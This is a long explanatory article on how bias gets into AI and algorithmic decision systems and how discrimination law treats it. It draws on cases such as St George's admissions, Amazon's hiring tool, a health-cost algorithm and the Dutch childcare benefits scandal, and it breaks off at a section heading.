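# Discrimination in AI decision-making: how bias carries over from the world, and what rules on testing and remedies can do

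## What counts as discrimination when a computer helps decide?

Discrimination in AI decision-making occurs when a computer system that scores, ranks or describes people leads an organisation to treat some of them worse on grounds that the law or ordinary morality rules out, such as race, sex, age or disability. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, banks to decide who gets a loan, landlords to vet tenants, welfare agencies to choose whom to investigate, and hospitals to decide who gets extra care. Organisations have often bought them hoping to make fairer decisions than their staff did. But most of the systems learn from records of earlier decisions and their results, so they may repeat past unfairness.

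Two trades have a claim on the subject, statistics and law, and they use some of the same words for different things.

### How a scoring system works

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a personal loan. Its past cases are the records of 50,000 loans from earlier years. The bank must first choose a target, the quantity that the system will predict. The target has to be something a computer can count, so the bank decides to predict whether a borrower will fall three months behind within two years, rather than whether they will be "a good customer". Each past loan then has a label, the recorded value of the target, which shows whether that borrower fell behind. The records also contain inputs, the facts the bank knew when it made the loan, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode.

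Two algorithms are involved, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) write in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that people often overlook the difference between them. A "trainer" searches the past cases for the way of combining inputs that best predicts the labels. It produces a "screener", a formula that turns a new applicant's inputs into a score. Suppose an applicant's score is 12%, meaning that about 12 in 100 such borrowers would fall behind. The bank's cut-off is 10%, so the system recommends refusal. Some banks then send the refusal letter automatically, while at others a loan officer sees the score first and can overrule the recommendation.

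People make choices all along this chain. The bank could have predicted profit instead of missed payments, or set the cut-off at 15%. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), addressed to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, says that reasonable people will disagree about what "good" means, and that each definition may affect protected groups differently. Often one organisation makes these choices and another uses the result. A software company (the provider) may build the system and the bank (the deployer) may buy it.

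Not every automated decision involves machine learning. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, distinguishes machine learning from rule-based systems, where a person writes the rule in advance, as when a tax program applies the statutory rate to an income bracket. A bank uses such a rule if it refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income. The rule isn't learned from data, but it can still disadvantage a group.

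The bank might instead use a language model, which its provider has trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, and then trained further to follow instructions. The bank might give it the application form, a covering letter and some bank statements, and ask for a rating from 1 to 10 with reasons. The bank supplies no past loans or labels, so the written instruction sets the target, and changing its wording may change the rating. The bank can't treat a 7 as an estimate of, say, the chance of repayment until someone has compared the ratings with what borrowers later did. The model also reads everything in the documents, including the applicant's name, whereas the bank's formula uses only its listed inputs.

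A language model applies what it learned from its training text. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of American civil rights groups, describes how such systems represent words as numbers based on the words that appear near them, and how researchers found "computer programmer" closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman". A bank can make the two kinds of system more alike by training a language model further on its own labelled loans, but then the choice of targets and labels matters again.

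### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. The list varies by statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

Direct discrimination, which Americans call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A bank formula that took points off for being a woman would be direct discrimination, and so would a loan officer's refusal to lend to women. Title VII, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, bars employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" a listed trait, and they cannot use business necessity to defend intentional discrimination. It also bars them from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or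 sex, even to close a gap between groups.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The bank might refuse far more applicants from one ethnic group even if its formula doesn't use ethnic origin, because the formula gives weight to postcodes and the city's neighbourhoods are segregated. The postcode here is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic.

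Most of the legal argument about automated systems concerns indirect discrimination, partly because intent is hard to locate in a machine. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists those whose intent might matter: the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose the data and tested the system, and the users. But anyone with the records can measure what the system does to different groups.

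### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three-step test

The American rule on neutral practices came from a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Dan River plant had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, in five departments. Until 1965 the company let Black employees work only in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 it had begun requiring a high school education for the better departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new recruits to pass two commercial aptitude tests to work anywhere but Labor. Soon after, it let existing employees without a high school education transfer out of Labor, but only if they passed two such tests.

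The requirements formally applied to everyone, but far fewer non-white men could meet the one for schooling. The federal government's brief to the court, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Griswold, Leonard and colleagues, 1970), cited census figures showing that 34.6% of white men over 25 had completed twelve years of school, compared with 12.8% of non-white men. The tests were even stricter. The company had set the pass mark at the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

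The lower courts found no racial purpose behind the requirements, and the court of appeals treated that as decisive. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that good intent does not make hiring procedures lawful if they work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to measuring ability to do the job. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing the work well and winning promotion. A vice president testified that the company had judged the requirements would improve the workforce, but it had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance. In the terms of the loan example, Duke Power had a score and a cut-off but had never checked them against a target.

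Later cases turned the ruling into a test with three steps, which the Leadership Conference's *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works* sets out. They are easiest to follow with the bank. (Title VII covers only employment, but the Leadership Conference counts the main federal credit and housing laws among those that use the same sort of framework, though the federal government has retreated from enforcing it since 2025.)

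1. **The claimant shows a disparity.** Of 1,000 white applicants the bank approves 600, and of 1,000 Black applicants 420. The second selection rate is 70% of the first, low enough to fail the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that flags anything under 80%. The claimant must tie the gap to a particular practice and show that chance is an unlikely explanation. In employment cases the right comparison is with people who were qualified and available, and not with the population at large.
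2. **The defendant shows necessity.** The bank produces evidence that its score predicts missed payments and that avoiding missed payments is a legitimate need of a lender. An employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. **The claimant shows an alternative.** Even if the bank succeeds, it can lose if the claimant identifies another way of deciding that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap, and the bank refuses to adopt it. The claimant might show that records of rent payments predict default about as well as postcodes do.

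The burden of proof at the second step has changed twice. In 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce evidence of a business justification, leaving the claimant to disprove it. Congress put the burden of proof back on the employer in 1991, when it wrote the test into Title VII. It also provided that a claimant who cannot separate the elements of a decision process may challenge the whole process as one practice. This provision looks useful for challenging a formula that combines hundreds of inputs.

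A trained system is usually easier to defend at step two than Duke Power's requirements were. Its maker built it to predict something, so there is usually evidence that it does. Barocas and Selbst expected the parties to argue instead about whether the predicted trait matters enough to justify using the system.

European law applies a similar test with fewer steps. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial and ethnic origin in employment, housing and publicly available goods and services. Under the directive, indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant has an objective justification. The defendant needs a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary to achieve it. There is no separate third step about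 alternatives, because a harsher method is hardly necessary if a gentler one would achieve the same aim. Once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |
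| Defence of a neutral rule | Business necessity | Objective justification |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Third step, for the claimant to show | Part of asking whether the means were necessary |

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, read the word "would" in the European definition to mean that nobody needs to have been harmed yet. On that reading, an auditor can assess a system before anyone uses it.

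### Bias is not the same as discrimination

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the thing it estimates. It is a property of a system, and someone with the right data can measure it. Calling something discrimination is a legal or moral judgment about how an organisation has treated people. Either can occur without the other, though Grazioso and colleagues note that researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

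Suppose the bank trained its system on loans from a recession, and it now overstates every applicant's risk by five percentage points. The bank has money for 600 loans and 1,000 applicants, and lends to the 600 with the lowest scores. Every score is wrong, yet exactly the same 600 people get loans as would have done with correct ones. The system has a statistical bias that has disadvantaged nobody. (With a fixed cut-off of 10% the same error would cost some people their loans, and if one ethnic group clustered just below the line it would bear most of the cost.)

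Including each applicant's ethnic origin in a scoring formula is direct discrimination, even if the scores are exactly right for every group and so have no statistical bias. The diploma rule at Duke Power involved no estimate, since an employee had either finished school or had not. Barocas and Selbst divided harmful systems into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good", which are accurate because they pick up real inequalities between groups. They thought American law handled the "too good" systems less cleanly.

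A gap between groups does not by itself prove discrimination. A hospital system that predicts an illness more often in men than in women may be right, if more men have it. Kleinberg and colleagues try to trace the gap to its source, which may be the choice of what to predict, the inputs, a badly fitted formula, or differences that existed before anyone applied. Courts then decide which of these the law forbids.

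Whether a decision counts as discrimination also depends on which traits the law protects. In 2023 a renter and a housing charity, Open Communities, sued the landlord Harbor Group over a chatbot that turned away people with government rent vouchers. According to the Leadership Conference, someone had configured the chatbot to reject them, so no biased prediction was involved. The federal Fair Housing Act permits landlords to discriminate by source of income, even intentionally, so the plaintiffs argued disparate impact by race, because voucher holders are disproportionately Black. Harbor Group settled and agreed to stop turning voucher holders away, so no court ruled on the claim.

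### What supporters hope for

The case for automating such decisions starts from the concern that the people who make them now can be prejudiced. A loan officer may dislike an applicant's accent without admitting it, or without knowing it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that unconscious prejudice does the most damage where human judgment is loosely structured, and that an algorithm has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives". An algorithm also applies the same formula to every applicant, regardless of the time of day or the branch.

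The stronger part of the argument may be that algorithms can be inspected. An investigator can rerun a scoring system thousands of times, changing only the applicant's sex, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision. The investigator can also find out which past cases the system was trained on, which inputs it had, and what it was trained to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that reading the code won't reveal what a system will do, but they think that running it and examining its data should reveal enough to make discrimination easier to prove.

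They also expect gains from accuracy alone. In their study of pretrial jailing decisions in New York, they estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could in principle cut the number jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten of those jailed, would have benefited most.

People who focus on the failures of automated decision-making also see some benefits. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that formal, data-driven procedures could leave less room for individual prejudice. The Leadership Conference gives the example of lenders who, by looking at cash flow, reach borrowers whom conventional credit files miss. Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits depend on builders choosing a system's target and data well, and on the law making them keep the training data and every other component for others to examine. Without such safeguards,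 they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

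## How does past discrimination get into an automated system?

A scoring system can produce prejudiced scores even if nobody wrote prejudice into it. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, the law review article behind their testimony to the commission, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue that the discrimination is almost always unintentional, which makes its source unusually hard to find or to explain to a court. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) lists 30 types of bias. Five routes matter most here, and one system can easily have several of them: prejudiced labels, a badly chosen target, thin data on some groups, feedback from the system's own decisions, and proxies.

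### Labels that record prejudiced decisions

In the loan example, a label showed whether a borrower fell behind, which doesn't depend on what anyone at the bank thought of them. Many organisations have no such independent record. An employer may have only its past judgments, such as whom it hired and how supervisors rated its staff. If it uses those as labels, the trainer will look for the formula that best reproduces the judgments, including any prejudice in them.

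Barocas and Selbst gave the commission the example of an employer that has always turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A system trained on its hiring records may learn to score such graduates lower. It may also learn to underrate disabled workers, if their managers did. The usual accuracy check won't catch this because it compares the system's output with the same past judgments, so a system that copies the prejudice will score better than one that doesn't.

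St George's Hospital Medical School in London had such a system working by 1979. The school received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places, and a staff member, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to choose whom to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Franglen studied how the selection panel graded applicants and adjusted the program until its grades correlated 90–95% with the panel's. The school hoped to save work and make the grading more consistent. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection. The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth.

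The program came to light by accident. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. Inside, an administrator, William Evans, was halfway through an application. Collier asked him to enter the applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. It gave the same applicant 37 when entered as a non-white woman. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. Evans said that the program penalized applicants far more for being non-white than for being women.

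Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which at the time enforced British law on race discrimination. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. *St. George's Medical School* (1988), in the parliamentary record Hansard, notes that the school accepted the allegations as proven. As many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race, about one for every eight interviews the school gave. The discrimination was direct, since sex and presumed race were both inputs to the system.

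The editorial stressed that the program had added no new bias and had only copied the panel's. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. But the computer made the discrimination easier to prove. Collier and Burke had already published accusations of racist and sexist selection at other London schools, but with the program they could change two entries on a screen and see the difference. That supports the hope that algorithms are easier to inspect than people. But a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential, although the school could have inspected the program at any time in those four years.

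Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a less clear case. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported on it for Reuters from interviews with five people who knew the project. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. They trained the models to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

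By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models were not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to be neutral to those particular terms, but had no guarantee that they wouldn't treat other terms the same way. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

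A shortage of women in the data would not by itself have led Amazon's tool to penalise the word "women's". Suppose Amazon had hired 5% of its male applicants and 5% of its female ones. A model trained on those decisions would have found no consistent connection between the word and rejection, however few CVs contained it. Either the labels favoured men, or the models scored applicants higher for resembling past ones. Reuters did not report what the labels were, or how many women the tool had marked down. The case is decent evidence that a hiring model can go wrong in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

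### A target that measures the wrong thing

An accurate label can still do harm if it records the wrong thing. The best-documented case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because these programmes are expensive, they use commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people a year.

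*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the scores that one of the most widely used products had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, together with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

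The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. This choice was understandable because sick people generally cost more, insurers' spending records are complete and tidy, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. The software did not use race as an input.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

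This happened because a Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than a white patient with the same number of illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and to research on distrust of doctors and on doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, better statistics could not have solved the problem, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low on need.

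To estimate the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is probably more than any real system could achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses the hospital recorded during that year, which a real system would have to predict.

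A second experiment better shows what is practical. The researchers used the hospital's data, excluding race, to train three new models that differed only in their target. Each row of the table describes the patients in one model's top 3%.

| Target | Black patients, as share of the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
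| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model flagged. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, so whether it became less accurate depends on which of these the programme is meant to find.

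When the researchers told the manufacturer what they had found, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried training the system to predict a combination of health and cost, using the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

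Doctors did much less to correct the scores than they could have. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given a Black share of 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same group would have given 26.9%.

Other fields also rely on substitutes for what they want to measure. Employers who want to predict performance predict supervisors' ratings instead. Researchers check COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, against new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes.

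### Thin data on some groups

Developers usually train a system to make the fewest errors overall, and getting a small group right does little to reduce that total. If a system correctly judges 99% of a majority of 9,500 people but only 70% of a minority of 500, its overall accuracy is nearly 98%, and someone who looks only at that number would think the system excellent.

The problem is worst when different things predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer with few older staff, whose best older workers have different backgrounds from its best younger ones. A system trained on its records will mostly learn what predicts success among younger workers. The employer may have so few older staff because it discriminated against older applicants in the past.

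Data can also lack detail about each person. Employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which costs nothing to look up. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended famous universities, so employers overlook more of the able candidates from those groups. More detailed information would help employers find these candidates, but Barocas and Selbst point out that employers may not think it worth the cost.

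The best-known evidence on data that underrepresents some groups is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which studied commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. It found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two photograph collections that researchers used as benchmarks for analysing faces. It then tested three companies' products on a more balanced collection, of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products got the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong at most 0.8% of the time, but their error rate for darker-skinned women was as high as 34.7%.

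The companies had not published their training photographs, so the study could not show directly that a lack of darker-skinned women in them had caused the errors. The errors could have other causes. Maghool and Ceravolo mention that routine steps such as normalising images can suppress features that matter for some groups. But the lopsided benchmarks help explain how such errors could go unnoticed.

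Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from identifying them, which is what the police want to do. A recognition system scores how similar two photographs are, and a false positive occurs when it matches photographs of two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems, reported in 2019 that false positives were often ten to a hundred times as common in some groups as in others. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not produce the usual excess of false positives between Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs affects these errors.

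More recent reports still describe large gaps. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), published in October by a company that sells face recognition, repeats the range of ten to a hundred times in discussing a police trial in Western Australia that scanned 905,117 faces. The company's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), published in November, discusses the Metropolitan Police's pilot of face recognition on officers' phones in London. It says the research behind the pilot suggests far higher error rates for Black and Asian people than for white men, and the highest false positive rate it cites is 9.9%, for Black women. CaraComp is summarizing other people's tests. The chance that an officer stops the wrong woman also depends on how similar the police require two faces to be, whose photographs they search, and what the officer does with a match, so the 9.9% figure does not measure it.

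### Feedback from the system's own decisions

Once an organisation uses a system to decide where to look, the system affects the data used to build its next version. Predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to choose where to send patrols, is the standard example.

Suppose a town has two areas with the same amount of crime. The police have 52 past records from the first area and 48 from the second, a difference that could easily be luck. Every day, software sends their only patrol to the area with more records. The patrol finds an offence every second day, as it would in either area. After 100 days it has found 50 offences, all in the first area, so the records stand at 102 and 48, and the first area's share has risen from 52% to 68%. Someone who looked only at the records would conclude that the first area has about twice as much crime and that the software was right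 to send the patrol there.

The police could instead divide the patrol's time between the areas in proportion to their records. That would stop the runaway growth but wouldn't correct the original error. New records would arrive in a ratio of 52 to 48 on average, so the areas would keep looking slightly different forever.

Reports from the public weaken the loop somewhat. Suppose the patrol still goes to the area with more recorded crime, but residents of each area also report an offence every second day. After 100 days the areas would have 152 and 98 recorded offences. The first area's share would be 61% and would keep rising towards two-thirds, even though half the town's crime is in the other area. So the loop should be weaker for burglary, which victims tend to report, than for drug possession, which the police mostly discover by looking for it.

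In the study that made the problem famous, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive policing algorithm on records of drug offences from Oakland, California. They found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, and the Oakland police had not used the algorithm to direct patrols. Obermeyer and colleagues cite the study to argue more generally that such software predicts measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups.

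In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that a system which learns only from what patrols discover can keep sending them back to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. They proposed giving an offence less weight the more likely the patrol was to be in that area anyway. Suppose the patrol spends 68 days in the first area and finds 34 offences, then spends 32 days in the second and finds 16. Dividing offences by days gives the correct rate for both areas, which is one offence every two days. This method only works if some patrols visit both areas. In the original example, nobody went to the second area for 100 days, so there would be nothing to reweight.

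A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it wrongly refuses nearly everyone from one district, it will make few loans there that could show its mistake. Similarly, welfare agencies that score claimants for fraud mostly find fraud among the people they choose to investigate.

### Why deleting race or sex doesn't work

Deleting protected characteristics from the data tends not to prevent discrimination, because other inputs still act as proxies for them. Leaving race out of the health software also made little difference because the software was predicting the wrong target.

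In a hypothetical example, a bank has had 1,000 applicants from each of two equally creditworthy groups, A and B. Its prejudiced loan officers approved 70% of group A and 50% of group B. The city has two districts, with 80% of group A living in one and 80% of group B in the other. The bank now trains a model on the officers' decisions. To make the model fair, it removes group membership, leaving district as the only input.

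| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants from group B | 200 | 800 |
| Past approvals from group A (70%) | 560 | 140 |
| Past approvals from group B (50%) | 100 | 400 |
| Approval rate, which becomes the score | 66% | 54% |

The model gives everyone in the north a score of 66% and everyone in the south 54%. The average score is therefore 63.6% in group A (four-fifths of 66 plus one-fifth of 54) and 56.4% in group B. Although the model has no information about anyone's group, 7.2 points of the original 20-point gap remain. More generally, if a share *s* of each group lives in its own district, the fraction of the gap that remains is (2*s* − 1)². The gap disappears when there is no segregation (*s* = 0.5), but 81% of it remains when 95% of each group lives in its own district.

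The 7.2-point gap in average scores is smaller than the prejudiced loan officers' 20-point gap in approvals, but the bank still has to turn the scores into decisions. If it sets the cut-off at 60%, it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The approval gap is now 60 points, three times what the loan officers produced, and group B's approval rate has fallen from 50% to 20%. The model has also harmed the 200 members of group A who live in the south and helped the 200 members of group B who live in the north.

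A real system has many inputs, and together they may reveal more about a person's group than a district does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone concludes that blocking information about protected categories will rarely protect the groups concerned. Amazon's engineers, for example, could neutralise the word "women's", but they couldn't be sure of finding every other word that men and women use differently.

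How much the remaining inputs reveal depends on the data, though writers on the subject sometimes assume they reveal a great deal. Using electronic health records, Cheng found in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* that the additional health information revealed little more about patients' race and ethnicity, and that any guess at a patient's race still contained a lot of error. An organisation should therefore measure how well its inputs predict a protected characteristic before deciding that deleting that characteristic is either useless or sufficient. Even a weak proxy can do a lot of damage if the cut-off falls in an unlucky place, as the arithmetic above shows.

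Deleting the proxies as well would discard some useful information. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would soon leave. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work, but Evolv decided not to use it because American cities are racially segregated. Other companies did use it for the same purpose. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to determine how strongly an input must be linked to a protected group before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it despite that link.

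An employer that wanted to discriminate could deliberately search for proxies and use them to hide its intent. Barocas and Selbst thought this was technically possible but less worrying than accidental discrimination. They reasoned that ordinary employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a bigoted employer has little need for such a complicated method.

### Should builders use protected data to reduce harm?

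If a system can discriminate without information about race or sex, it may be better for its builders to have and use that information. The most modest use is to measure gaps between groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. After the St George's inquiry, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form, so that medical schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who applied. The *British Medical Journal* editorial called it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them, but supported the recommendation.

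Builders can also use protected data to repair the training data, as Cofone recommends. In the bank example, the loan officers approved 700 members of group A and 500 of group B. The bank can weight these past cases so that each approval in group A counts as 6/7 of a case and each approval in group B as 6/5. It then adjusts the weights of the refusals so that each group still totals 1,000 cases. Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 60%. If the bank retrains the model on district alone, north and south both score 60%. The bank needs to know the group of each past applicant to do this, but it doesn't need to ask new applicants for theirs.

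If the bank added group membership to the inputs but left the labels alone, the model would give group A a score of 70% and group B 50%, just as the loan officers did. Adding race to the health software wouldn't have helped much either, because its predictions of cost were already about right for both groups.

One objection is that the repair depends on knowing what the records would have looked like without discrimination. The example assumed that the two groups were equally creditworthy, which a real bank can't do. If part of the gap reflected real differences in income or debt, equal weights would make the model overestimate some applicants' creditworthiness and underestimate others', and some people would get loans they couldn't repay. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst say there is often no obvious way to adjust data tainted by past discrimination. A bank could avoid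 some of this problem by training the model to predict repayment, but it has repayment records only for people its loan officers approved.

Many people also object on principle to an organisation sorting individuals by race for any purpose, including a good one. Barocas and Selbst trace the disagreement to two theories of what discrimination law is for. Under the first, called anticlassification, the law should stop decision-makers from classifying people by protected characteristics at all. Under the second, antisubordination, the law should undo the disadvantages of groups that have suffered discrimination, and ignoring race may preserve those disadvantages.

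Cofone finds that existing law requires a builder not to consider the protected characteristic, to avoid disparate treatment, but also to consider it, to avoid disparate impact. Gillis and Spiess make the related argument in *Big Data and Discrimination* that the legal restrictions on loan pricing, which developed around human decisions, work less well for algorithms that use large amounts of data.

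The principled objection to using race is much weaker for measurement than for the other uses. Counting how many people of each race a bank approves changes nobody's score, and without the count the bank can't tell whether deleting race has worked. Reweighting is harder to classify because it treats past cases differently by race to produce a formula that treats new applicants from the same district alike. People who agree about the arithmetic may still disagree about whether that is discrimination.

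## What happened when welfare agencies scored claimants for fraud?

Agencies that pay benefits can't look closely at every claim, so many use a score to choose which ones to investigate. A high score isn't proof of fraud. What happens to a claimant with a high score depends on the agency's rules and staff, and in the Netherlands the rules and staff probably did more damage than the scoring.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

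The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax office pays this in advance and works out afterwards what each family was entitled to, so some families inevitably have to repay part of it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses official documents to reconstruct how the office came to treat such families as criminals.

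In 2013 the office began using a "risk classification model" on applications and renewals. Its developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and gave points to several dozen risk factors. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant.

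One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher risk scores. According to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, the Dutch data protection regulator found that the office had used nationality in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018 and judged this discriminatory. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak because a yes-or-no question about citizenship sorts people by nationality, even if it doesn't distinguish Ghanaians from Turks.

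Officials also used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that tax staff had instructions to use people's nationality and appearance to judge their fraud risk. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the tax office had been up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). That figure covers every kind of check, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the model.

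### From a high score to a ruinous debt

The office stopped a family's payments as soon as the model selected them. A civil servant then reviewed the application without knowing why the model had scored it highly, and could label the parents as fraudsters for any mistake, however small. The office also had to show that it recovered enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible.

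The office could demand the whole childcare benefit back if a parent had forgotten to sign the childcare contract or had underpaid their own share of the bill. Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €8,000, and each underpays its share by €100. The poorer family has received 96% of the bill and must repay €7,680. The richer family has received a third of the bill and must repay about €2,670. If a family labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the office presumed intent or gross negligence and did not let it repay in instalments. So if a civil servant labels both families as fraudsters, only the poorer one loses that option. The recovery rules did not mention ethnic origin, but they hurt poor families most, and many of those families belonged to ethnic minorities.

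### Why families could not contest it

Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money, but the office refused to tell them what it thought was wrong or which documents were missing. They could not find out how the model had scored them, and the civil servant handling the case could not have explained the score.

For years, the courts did not help the parents. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its disastrous consequences were known (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The court began to consider whether a repayment was proportionate only in 2019, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). The court apologised to parents in 2021.

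The office also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, called FSV. The regulator found that staff in two departments had for a time ticked the "fraud" box when nobody had established any fraud, according to findings published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2023). If an investigation found nothing, nobody recorded that result, and the suspicion stayed on file. Anyone who trained a model on such a list would be using innocent people as examples of fraud.

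### How the scandal came out

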